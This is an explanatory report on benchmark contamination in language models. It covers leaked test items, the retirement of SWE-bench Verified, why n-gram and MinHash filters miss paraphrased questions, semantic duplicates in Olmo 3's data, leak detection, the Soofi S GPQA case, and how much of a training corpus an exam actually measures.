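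The researchers also tried changing the numbers or wording of the problems, and accuracy fell to almost zero at every level of exposure. The models had memorized particular solutions without learning any mathematics. But they were too small to solve competition problems on their own, so the experiment provides little evidence about a large model that partly remembers a solution and can work out the rest.

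The same leak can also account for most of a score or almost none of it depending on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Raising the temperature from 0, where the model always picks the likeliest token, to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with little exposure to the questions. It cut the scores of heavily exposed models by a factor of up to 40, because one token that departs from a memorized solution is enough to stop a model from reproducing the rest.

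### What later training does to a leak

Models forget leaked questions if they then train on enough new text. Bordt and colleagues put all the leaked questions into one early stretch of a small model's training, then continued with fresh text. After five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of training data, the model did no better on the leaked questions than on questions that had not leaked, even when the leaked ones had appeared 144 times.

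OLMo-7B, a larger open model, showed the same tendency. Adding four copies of each of four tests to its training data raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After further training for 13 percent of the steps remaining in its original schedule, 87 percent of that gain had disappeared. A gain of about 2 points remained on two of the tests, with no significant gain on the other two.

This seriously challenged the view that any leak makes a score worthless. Developers now routinely train on far more data than the Chinchilla amount. Bordt and colleagues estimated from the training settings of Meta's Llama 3 405B that the model had probably forgotten the first 10 percent of its data. They based this on weight decay, a routine step that shrinks all parameters slightly at each update and so gradually reduces the effect of earlier updates.

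Models forget less when copies of test questions are spread throughout training, because some copies appear late. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) spread copies this way in *Train Once, Answer All*, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about seven times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. Four copies raised the score by only about 1 point, but 144 copies still raised it by 19.

The score gain from leaked questions can also return after it fades. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, continued pretraining four models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of two tests, GSM8K and the programming test MBPP. By the end of this training, the exposed and clean versions scored about the same, which is consistent with the work on forgetting.

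The researchers then trained both versions further on the tests' official practice problems, which contained none of the test items. After this training, the exposed version scored more than 2 points higher in nearly every comparison, with a largest gap of 4 points. The leak had evidently left some effect that was not visible in the earlier scores. Developers almost always train a model further in some similar way before release, so checking for inflated scores right after pretraining is not enough.

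After training on worked solutions, the exposed models had an advantage only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and receives a reward for correct answers, they also had an advantage, though a smaller one, on related tests that had not leaked. The models may have learned something useful from the leaked questions, but the related mathematics test consists of altered GSM8K problems, so remembering the originals could also have helped on that test.

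Schaeffer and colleagues found that training on MATH's practice problems made models better at predicting the test's solutions if they had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test, but worse if they had seen more. The heavily exposed models had more memorized text to forget. This result is compatible with Kocyigit and Yildirim's, since they used only five copies and compared each exposed model with a matching model that had not seen the test.

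A leak that would fade during the pretraining of a general model may survive in a specialist one. In the veterinary case, the company trains on the handbook last, so little new text follows the exam questions in its appendix. If the company also repeats the handbook, the model trains on each question several times. Bordt and colleagues found that forgetting was incomplete when they kept training on the same 100 million tokens instead of new text.

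### The end of SWE-bench Verified

Developers often have to decide what to do about a leak without knowing how many points it adds to a score. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark it had helped establish as a standard. The benchmark has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. The projects, including the original fixes, are public, and many developers train models on them.

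OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for leaks that used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about every task, for up to 15 turns, varying the prompts to draw out memorized details. All three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so when given little more than the task's identification number.

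There are signs that this knowledge affected scores. One task's hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not clearly ask for. During the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If leaked knowledge explains all 31, those tasks alone added 6.2 points to its score, but some may have been lucky guesses. OpenAI gives no overall estimate of the effect.

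Faulty tests increased the advantage a model got from the leak. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 tasks that one of its earlier models often failed, and they found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4 percent), which make up 16 percent of the benchmark. Many of the faulty tests reject correct solutions, for instance by requiring a function name that the task description doesn't mention. A model that failed all 82 tasks could not score above 84 percent, and the best published score had already reached 80.9 percent. Near that limit, remembering the original fix can earn a model points that better programming skills would not.

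Stopping was reasonable even without a measured effect, because the benchmark could no longer show whether a new model was better. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group's page for its own test results, now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same search found fewer and milder leaks and no model reproduced a complete fix.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found similar problems in a newer test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that an AI agent carries out on a computer. While working on 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. An AI judge counted these cases, so the totals are approximate. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a task on four-part harmony, it gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test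 checks, which the task doesn't mention.

### Do private tests last longer?

Keeping a test private prevents most direct leaks, so one might expect private tests to stay useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, found no sign of this. They studied 60 benchmarks and asked which had become saturated, meaning that the best models score so close together near the top that the test no longer separates them. Their index compares the gap between the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth best, *s*₅, with the standard error of that gap:

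$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right)$$

*S* is 1 if the five models are tied and falls toward 0 as the gap grows relative to the error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, with an index of at least 0.7. Public and private benchmarks did not differ meaningfully.

The comparison is weak because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a substantial difference. The index also overstates how hard it is to tell models apart on long tests. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the error from the square root of the number of items, so a test with 10,000 items counts as if it had 100. If the top scores on such a test ran from 90 down to 88 percent, the index would be about 0.8, which is high saturation. By the usual calculation, that 2-point gap would be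 more than four standard errors.

A benchmark can saturate without its scores being inflated. Scores can bunch near the top because the models have all become good at the task, and this will happen to a private test too. A leak may even make a benchmark look less saturated if it raises one model's score above the rest, as apparently happened with ERNIE. The study is good evidence that keeping a test secret will not keep it difficult, but it cannot show that leaks are harmless.

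Larger tests were less saturated in the study, and expert-written tests seemed to resist saturation better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Even if the veterinary exam stays private, the examiner will need more or harder questions to tell the leading models apart once they all score about 95 percent on its 200 items.

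## Why do filters miss reworded test questions?

Developers usually search their training corpus for test questions and remove any they find, a step called decontamination. Most filters compare wording, so they can find copied questions but not reworded or translated ones. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026), a report on a family of open models, reports this limitation in its own filter.

### Three ways to compare wording

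Suppose the veterinary exam contains this item, with the answer "calcium":

> A dairy cow collapses two days after calving and cannot stand. Which mineral is most likely low in her blood?

A study guide in the training corpus has a reworded version with the same answer:

> Some 48 hours after giving birth, a milking cow goes down and is unable to get up. What element is she probably short of?

The most common check looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-3's developers counted a shared run of 13 words as contamination. Such a filter standardizes both texts, for instance by stripping punctuation, then flags any training document that contains a 13-word run from the test item. The exam's cow question has 20 words and therefore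 eight such runs. An exact copy matches all eight, but the study guide's version matches none because it shares no two consecutive words with the exam's version.

The filter in *K2-Horizon* uses runs of eight tokens for questions. It stores these runs in an index as hashes (short numerical fingerprints), scans each training document for matches, and extends each match token by token to find its full length. The developers chose eight tokens instead of the tool's default of five so that a match would require a longer overlap. They found contamination in at most 0.026 percent of the documents in any part of their data.

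A second check looks for a shared string of characters, and for GPT-4, OpenAI set the threshold at 50. The longest string the two cow questions share is eight characters, including spaces, from "days after" and "hours after".

MinHash, the third method, estimates how similar two whole texts are. It breaks each text into a set of short word runs and compares the sets by their Jaccard similarity, the share of all the runs that occur in both:

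$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Comparing every pair of documents directly would take too long. MinHash applies many hash functions to each set and keeps only the smallest value from each function. For each function, the chance that two sets have the same smallest value equals *J*, so the share of matching values estimates the similarity. A typical threshold is 0.8, but the two cow questions have a similarity of 0 on runs of two or more words and only 0.13 on single words, because they share 5 of 38 different words.

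MinHash helps remove near-identical documents from a corpus, but it can miss even an exact copy of a question inside a long document. If a chapter contains 5,000 different three-word runs, including all 18 from the exam's cow question, the chapter's similarity to the question is 18/5,000, or 0.0036.

Even when these filters find little or no overlap, a model could still have learned a reworded test question and its answer. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) used the 13-gram method to check 12 benchmarks with 303,139 items. In nine of the benchmarks, fewer than 0.3 percent of the items matched. The paper argues that a model trained without any such overlap cannot have memorized the items, but this is true only of word-for-word copies.

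### Rephrased questions in 2023

Yang and colleagues showed how much training on reworded test questions could raise a score. They had a language model rephrase the questions in several benchmarks, then trained small models on the rephrased versions. Llama 2 13B's score rose from 54.8 to 85.9 percent on MMLU and from 28.7 to 95.3 percent on GSM8K. The exposure was deliberate and heavy, with 16 passes over the rephrased MMLU questions.

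In one comparison, a filter that looks for matching runs of ten words found none of the rephrased or translated MMLU questions. This result was almost guaranteed, because the procedure reworded a question again whenever a filter still caught it. The experiment therefore shows that rewording can defeat the filter, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary rewording does.

Making the filter stricter creates false alarms. For example, two different algebra questions in MMLU trigger an n-gram match because they share the same list of options ("True, True", "False, False" and so on). Yang and colleagues also tried embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. No single similarity threshold worked for every subject, because one that suited abstract algebra missed rephrased sociology questions, and one low enough to catch those flagged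 many unrelated algebra questions.

Their solution was to use embeddings only to find the closest training examples for each test item, and then ask a strong language model whether any of them was the same question. On rephrased and translated MMLU items, this method had an F1 score of at least 0.94. (F1 combines the share of duplicates found with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

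CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises written by an OpenAI model, contained rephrased versions of 21 of the 164 problems in the HumanEval coding test, although nobody had planted them there. Developers now train on far more machine-written text, so a corpus can contain reworded test questions even if nobody copied the test.

### The search through Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) carried out a much larger search in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, using Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is public. They counted a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item, and they call training on such duplicates soft contamination.

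The researchers computed embeddings for a 1 percent sample of the pretraining data and all the data used in later training, about 260 gigabytes of text. For each test item, they ranked the training texts by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. From the top 0.1 percent in each of five datasets, they took either the 100 closest texts or a random 100. They used one language model to check whether each text duplicated the test item, and a stronger one to recheck the flagged pairs.

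Every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9 percent of the problems in a harder test taken from the programming contest site CodeForces. The search also found that the reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team has since corrected this.

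The researchers checked the first judge against 190 pairs they had labeled. It recognized at least 96 percent of the pairs that posed the same task. It missed 30.4 percent of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem, and it wrongly marked at most 5.5 percent of non-duplicates as duplicates. Because the judge missed many duplicates and the search covered only the closest texts, the researchers call their figures lower bounds.

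That is probably right for MBPP, where about 40 percent of the sampled candidates were duplicates. The CodeForces figure is less certain, because a problem counts as duplicated if the judge wrongly accepts even one of its 100 or more candidates. If the judge wrongly accepted only 1 percent of candidates, and its mistakes were independent, 63 percent of problems would have at least one false duplicate among 100 candidates. The judge accepted none of the 23 unrelated CodeForces pairs in the human check, but such a small sample can't rule out a 1 percent error rate. The second judge presumably removed some of the mistakes.

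Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published filters on the duplicate pairs they had found.

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| **50-character match (GPT-4)** | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| **13-word overlap (GPT-3)** | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| **Olmo 3's filter** | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5's filter** | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| **MinHash with a 13-gram check** | 0.09% | 0.00% |
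| **All tested methods together** | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These percentages understate what the filters would remove from raw data, because the Olmo team had already decontaminated the corpus and the easiest cases were probably gone. They do show that a second pass with similar tools would achieve little. Of the nine model releases the researchers reviewed, only the one for Gemini 2.5 mentions a check based on meaning, and it doesn't describe the method.

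### Most of the duplicates are not paraphrases

Many of these duplicates differ more from the test item than the two cow questions differ from each other. Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort 2,350 of the pairs by type. Only 9.9 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 19.3 percent of the MBPP ones were paraphrases in the same language. The largest group, 63.2 percent for CodeForces and 42.9 percent for MBPP, consisted of different problems that the same algorithm solves.

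One MBPP item asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any substring of a binary string. Its supposed duplicate asks for the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. A programmer who knew the second problem and saw that its solution also solves the first would normally get credit for understanding. Another item asks for the volume of a sphere, and its match is a short C function for the same task, which gives the wrong answer because C rounds 4/3 down to 1. Almost any large collection of code will contain a similar function.

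Text filters therefore miss most of these pairs, and it is not obvious that developers should remove them all. For a test of domain facts, a filter that caught every semantic duplicate would also delete much of the material that teaches those facts, including the handbook's sentence on the cause of milk fever.

### Training on half a test

To find out whether semantic duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, the "seen" items, then tested it on the original items from both halves. The training examples included worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5.

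One benchmark used MuSR's murder mysteries, long stories in which the model must decide which of two suspects is guilty. Each story comes with a tree of its underlying facts, so the researchers could make duplicates by writing a new story from the tree, either unchanged or after changing some facts that don't affect the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent. For MuSR it shows the most heavily altered duplicates, and for ZebraLogic the paraphrases.

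| Test | Before training | After exact copies (seen / unseen) | After semantic duplicates (seen / unseen) | Related test, before and after semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 87.5 / 87.9 | TrueDetective: 28.3, 29.8 |
| **ZebraLogic** | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 | ARC-Challenge: 50.1, 49.3 |
| **MBPP** | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | HumanEval: 55.3, 67.0 |

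Training on semantic duplicates of MuSR questions raised accuracy by more than 20 points, as much as training on exact copies did. The gain was just as large on the half of the benchmark the model had not seen. Training on the non-duplicate texts with the most similar embeddings changed the score by less than 3 points, so similar subject matter was not enough to produce the gain.

An equal gain on both halves suggests that the model got better at this kind of mystery and did not simply remember particular cases. The worked solutions also contributed, since accuracy rose by about 16 points instead of 20 when a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote them. The MuSR result may therefore reflect practice on the test's format as much as leaked questions.

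Results on the other two tests, ZebraLogic and MBPP, were mixed. Training on paraphrases hardly raised accuracy on ZebraLogic, and combining them with reordered clues and substituted categories lowered it by almost 9 points. On MBPP, exact copies helped mainly on the seen items, while semantic duplicates helped on both seen and unseen items. The 7-point gain on unseen items could partly be chance, since each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Olmo 3 had already trained on many ZebraLogic items and on duplicates of every MBPP item, so neither experiment started with an uncontaminated model.

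### Duplicates at a natural rate

A second experiment mixed the duplicates into ordinary training data. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated the rate of duplicates from MBPP, where about 40 percent of the texts in the top 0.1 percent were duplicates. Multiplying the two percentages gives 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples for each test item.

They then replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary examples with semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each, and trained a copy of the model on the resulting set. They trained other copies on the clean set or on a set with 500 exact duplicates. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the 125 unseen mysteries was as follows.

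| Model | Clean training | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Olmo-3-7B** | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

The semantic duplicates raised scores by 10 to 11 points in all three models. The Olmo result is the weakest because there was no gain after five passes, and part of the later gap came from a drop in the clean model's score from 57.4 to 51.0 percent, which is about what guessing between two suspects would achieve.

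The rate is "natural" only for beginners' Python exercises, which are very common in training data. The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. And because all 125 mysteries had duplicates at once, murder mysteries made up 5 percent of the training set. The experiment therefore shows what would happen if MuSR problems were as common as easy programming exercises. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that closed corpora may contain more duplicates than Olmo 3's, since developers increasingly rephrase training text on purpose.

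### Is the generalization shallow?

Spiesberger and colleagues call an improvement shallow generalization if it extends to unseen items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. A model that improves this way has learned something more general than individual answers, but its higher score still overstates how well it reasons or programs.

The evidence that the gains don't extend beyond the benchmark is weak, as the researchers acknowledge. Olmo 3 scored only 28 percent on TrueDetective, the related test for MuSR, when guessing would give about 24. A model could get somewhat better at detective stories without scoring higher on a test this hard. ARC-Challenge, the related test for ZebraLogic, has science questions instead of logic puzzles. HumanEval is a much better match for MBPP, since both consist of short programming problems, and the HumanEval score rose by almost 12 points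 after training on semantic duplicates. So the gain did extend to the related test in the comparison with the most suitable control.

The researchers recommend also reporting the model's score on a control benchmark, a test from the same field that the model already scores well above chance on. For the veterinary exam, the control could be a second exam written by different examiners. If the model gained 15 points on the original exam and none on the control, its developer should suspect the original exam score.

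### Looking for leaks without the corpus

Outsiders usually can't search a developer's training corpus, so they look for signs in the model's behavior that it was trained on the test items. The simplest test measures how well the model predicts an item's text, on the assumption that models predict text from their training data unusually well. But a model also predicts common phrases and simple sentences well, even when it wasn't trained on the item.

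Min-K% is meant to correct for this by averaging the log probabilities of only the least likely tokens, such as the bottom 20 percent. An unseen text usually contains a few words that the model rates as very unlikely, and a memorized one should contain fewer. Another test compares the probability the model assigns to the benchmark's items in their published order and in shuffled orders. The published order should not be consistently more probable unless the model was trained on the file, but the test assumes that the items entered the corpus in that order. All three tests depend on familiarity with particular wording, so they are poorly suited to finding paraphrases.

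*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) reports that results for a single item are often too noisy to use. Newer methods therefore combine weak signals from many items and compare them with a reference set the model has not seen. But if the reference questions differ from the test questions in style or difficulty, that difference may look like exposure to the test. The paper treats this distribution shift as one of the main ways these audits fail.

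Detection is harder still for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested ten detection methods on models with known leaks. Training advanced reasoning models on test questions with worked reasoning raised their scores sharply, but almost all the methods did little better than guessing. In models still being turned into reasoning models, the methods could detect a leak at first, but later reinforcement learning on clean problems hid it.

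Leaks can also happen during reinforcement learning. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) found no existing way to test detectors on such leaks, and built one by adding half the problems from two AIME competitions to a model's training data. While detectors remain so poorly tested, a negative result is weak evidence that a model has not seen a test.

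### The GPQA leak in Soofi S

Reworded test questions can easily slip through filters, and open data can expose them, as a case from July 2026 shows. A German consortium had released Soofi S, an open model for German and English whose training data included QA-base, a collection of paraphrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks. Soon after the release, people examining the published data noticed that QA-base also contained paraphrased GPQA test questions, in English and machine-translated German.

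Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, attribute the mistake to the way GPQA was labelled. GPQA has only test questions, but the website that hosts it files them under the default name "train". The consortium's software selected data by that name, so it included GPQA. It included three other benchmarks for the same reason, none of which the consortium had used to evaluate the model.

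QA-base made up only about 0.05 percent of the data pool for the second phase of training. During that phase, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4 percent. The developers saw nothing suspicious because scores on other tests also rose, by 18.3 points on HumanEval and 9 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU.

The leak's share of the 11-point rise is unknown. Comparing Soofi S with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture but different training data, gives a clue. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that Soofi S was 9.6 points ahead on GPQA-Diamond in the original results. Its lead on the English average, recalculated without GPQA, is 0.6 points. The leak may explain much of the difference, but Soofi S was also 7.5 points better at English mathematics, so some of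 the science gain could be real.

The consortium withdrew its GPQA scores, removed the affected items from QA-base and recalculated all models' averages. It now checks each dataset against a list based on the original publications, which addresses the cause. It also screens the training data for n-gram overlap with its tests, but that would probably have missed these questions because they were paraphrased or translated.

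*MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a project that translates training text into 36 languages, also warns that translated test items can evade such filters. Models trained with and without n-gram filtering of the English source documents showed no consistent difference in performance. Either the unfiltered text contained too few test items to matter, or the filter left enough reworded ones to have the same effect on scores.

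### Publishing a test in a form models can't learn

Because filters are unreliable, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues propose in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (May 2026) that examiners publish test questions in a form that a model can answer but not learn from.

The proposal relies on how Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, process a prompt. At each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, called keys and values. It stores them in a cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole prompt again for each new token. For each item, the examiner would publish

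$$\left(\{K^{(l)}_{1:t},\, V^{(l)}_{1:t}\}_{l=1}^{L},\; h^{(L-1)}_{t},\; Y\right)$$

where *K* and *V* are the keys and values for the question's *t* tokens at each of *L* layers, *h* is the model's internal state for the last token just before the final layer, and *Y* is the answer in plain text. A model can continue from these numbers and produce an answer. Al-Lawati and colleagues argue that it can't train on the question, because ordinary training needs the question's tokens.

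The released data must meet three conditions: recovering the question from it must be impractical, the model should answer as it would from the original text, and other models should be able to use the data too. The third is difficult because each model has its own internal representation. The examiner would encode the questions with one widely used model, and developers would translate the encoded questions for their own models. The paper cites evidence that such translation is possible, but it doesn't test the whole scheme on a benchmark.

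Translation errors could also lower a score for reasons unrelated to ability, and outsiders couldn't read the questions to find faulty ones. For Llama 2 7B, the cache for 100,000 tokens takes 50 gigabytes, though Al-Lawati and colleagues estimate that compression could reduce this to 350 megabytes. The method works only for Transformers, and it poorly suits conversations and agent tasks, where the input depends on what the model has done so far.

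The most serious doubt is whether the questions would stay hidden. Researchers have reconstructed prompts from stored keys and values, although this works much less well on many newer models. The format may not prevent training either, since a developer could hold the stored numbers fixed and adjust the model until it gives the published answer. Asking the model to restate the question might be even easier. Even an imperfect restatement would be a paraphrase of the test item, which the usual filters would miss.

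## What happens when the benchmark and the corpus cover different facts?

Even when no questions have leaked, an exam score can fail to reflect most of what a model learned in training. The model in the veterinary example learned 200 new facts but gained only 6 points. A short formula gives the expected gain for any combination of test and corpus.

### The expected gain

If a model knows a share *a* of the answers and guesses the rest blindly with success rate *g*, its expected score is *a* + (1 − *a*)*g*. Learning another 1 percent of the answers therefore raises the expected score by only 1 − *g* percentage points, because the model was already guessing some of them correctly.

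Domain training changes *a* in two ways. If *k* is the benchmark coverage, the base model already knew a share *p* of the covered answers, and training taught it a share *m* of the others, so it newly knows *k*(1 − *p*)*m* of all items. Training also made it forget the answers to a share *f* of all items. Multiplying the net change by 1 − *g* gives

$$\text{gain} = k(1-p)m(1-g) - f(1-g)$$

On a four-option exam, the guessing rate *g* is 0.25. If the corpus covers a quarter of the items, the base model knows 60 percent of the covered facts, and training teaches it half of the covered facts it didn't know, the expected gain is 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 3.75 points. If the model also forgets 4 percent of the exam's facts, the gain falls to 0.75 points. On a matched test, which asks only about corpus facts that the base model didn't know, the same learning raises the score by 37.5 points.

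| Test | *k* | *p* | *m* | *f* | Expected gain | Standard error with 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exam, nothing forgotten** | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.75 points | 1.8 points |
| **Exam, some facts forgotten** | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.75 points | 2.0 points |
| **Matched test of new facts** | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 37.5 points | 2.9 points |

The standard errors are for the difference between the two models' scores on the same items. They hold if the base model knows 60 percent of the whole exam and each model guesses independently. A gain of 3.75 points is about two standard errors, so roughly half of such experiments would find no significant effect. With forgetting, the trained model would score lower than its base model about one time in three. The exam would need about 14,000 items, as many as all of MMLU, for a gain of 0.75 points to equal two standard errors. On the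 matched test, the gain is almost 13 standard errors.

The formula assumes that each item depends on one fact, that the model always answers correctly when it has learned that fact, and that it otherwise guesses at random. It also assumes that training doesn't help with items the corpus doesn't cover. Training on more text about a field might help a model use what it has already learned, which would make the gain larger. The gain would also be larger if the model had strongly favored wrong answers about some of the facts before training, since it would have scored below the guessing rate on them.

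It is safer to build a matched test from facts that the base model can't have known, such as recent or invented ones. If the test instead uses the items that the base model got wrong, a model that learned nothing would still get about a quarter of them right by guessing again.

A researcher also can't tell from an exam gain alone how much the model learned. If the corpus covered half of the exam and the model learned only a quarter of the new facts, the gain would again be 3.75 points. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to measure separately how much of the exam the corpus covers.

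### Finding out what the corpus covers

One way to measure coverage is to count the documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues did this for two sets of trivia and search questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023). For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. A program first matched names to database entries, so that different names for the same person or place counted together. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

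Such counts include many documents that don't state the answer. When Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 questions, only 33 percent of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 percent were relevant but insufficient. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) notes that counts can also make a false claim about familiar names look well supported. For example, many documents mention both Dante and Ravenna because he died there, so a count of name pairs would seem to support the claim that he was born there.

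Kandpal and colleagues also discarded every question with a count of zero, because they thought the program had probably misidentified a name. That was reasonable for studying how frequency affects accuracy, but we can't use their data to estimate what share of the questions the corpus covers, since questions about missing facts would be among those discarded.

In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) looked for the answers to benchmark questions by searching FineWeb-Edu, a collection of 97 million educational web pages used to train a family of small open models called nanochat. For each question, they retrieved the 100 pages that best matched its words and searched them for the text of the reference answer. A language model then read up to 256 words on either side of each match and judged whether the passage answered the question.

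The search found the answer string for 73.9 percent of the items in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, but only 66.2 percent passed the final check. For SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the figures were 78.9 and 70.9 percent. One false match involved a question about who had won a women's basketball championship. The answer was South Carolina, but the search found a page about another team's loss to South Carolina. Matching strings alone would have overstated benchmark coverage by about 8 points on both tests.

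The search can also miss answers that a page words differently, or that appear on a page outside the top 100. As a check, Gu and colleagues tested a nanochat model on the questions for which they had found no support. On Natural Questions, it correctly answered 0.8 percent of these, against 19.6 percent of the supported ones. This suggests that most of the unsupported facts were missing or rare. But the check also required an exact match with the reference answer. If a reference answer has unusual wording, the search won't find it in the corpus, and the model's answer probably won't match it either.

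In an open-book check, a model answers the question with the retrieved passages in its prompt, which avoids the problem of wording. But the model may not need the passage. A nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters correctly answered 49.2 percent of the supported Natural Questions items when given a passage containing the answer, and 19.4 percent when given only an irrelevant passage. A weak model therefore misses many answers that the passage contains, and a strong model already knows many of them. A better check is to ask a strong model whether the passage states the answer, as Gu and colleagues did in the last step of their search.

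Any such check also depends on the search that supplies the passages. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared claims from chatbots' medical answers with 30.3 million passages from research papers, clinical references and textbooks. The same judging model, given the same claims and corpus, reported no evidence for 26 percent of the claims with one search tool and 8 percent with another. The first tool would have made the corpus appear to cover much less.

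Huang and colleagues distinguish three reasons for such failures: the evidence may be missing from the corpus, hard to find, or in a different form from the claim. For example, a claim might give an adult dose of ibuprofen in milligrams, while the passage gives the dose per kilogram of body weight. Only missing evidence means the corpus lacks the fact. The judge's verdicts also need checking, since even with the better search the judge caught only about a quarter of the errors clinicians had marked.

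### How often the corpus states a fact

The share *m* that a model learns depends on both coverage and the support count, which is the number of separate training documents that contain the answer to an item. The best-known early evidence comes from Kandpal and colleagues, who tested BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on trivia questions. BLOOM answered about 25 percent correctly when 10 documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55 percent when 10,000 did.

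To test whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model twice, first on the full corpus and then without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30 percent of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions with many relevant documents in the full corpus but only slightly on questions with few, because the first model already got most of those wrong.

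People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. But the people had the relevant text in front of them, so this tested reading rather than memory, and the retraining experiment is stronger evidence.

Newer work supports the link between frequency and recall. In *NanoKnow*, the larger models were more than twice as accurate on questions with more than 50 supporting documents as on those with one to five. Supplying a passage that contained the answer reduced this difference, especially on SQuAD.

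Experiments with invented facts give a cleaner measurement because researchers know exactly how often the model saw each one. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million parameters learned quickly over roughly the first 300 exposures to a fact, and accuracy leveled off at around 1,000. Studies of natural text report much slower learning. The paper suggests these studies overcount exposures by including documents that mention a name but not the fact. The manual check by Kandpal and colleagues fits this explanation, since two thirds of their matching documents lacked enough information to answer the question.

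Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined frequency and model size in one equation. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields with millions of publications to narrow ones with fewer than 50. A program compared each reference's title, authors, year and other details with bibliographic databases and gave it a score from 0 to 1. For 16 of the models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted

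$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

where *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The other three symbols are constants estimated from the data. The equation explains 60 percent of the variation in quality between combinations of model and topic. In the middle of the range, ten times as many publications went with a rise of about 0.08, and ten times as many parameters with a rise of about 0.22 in most model families.

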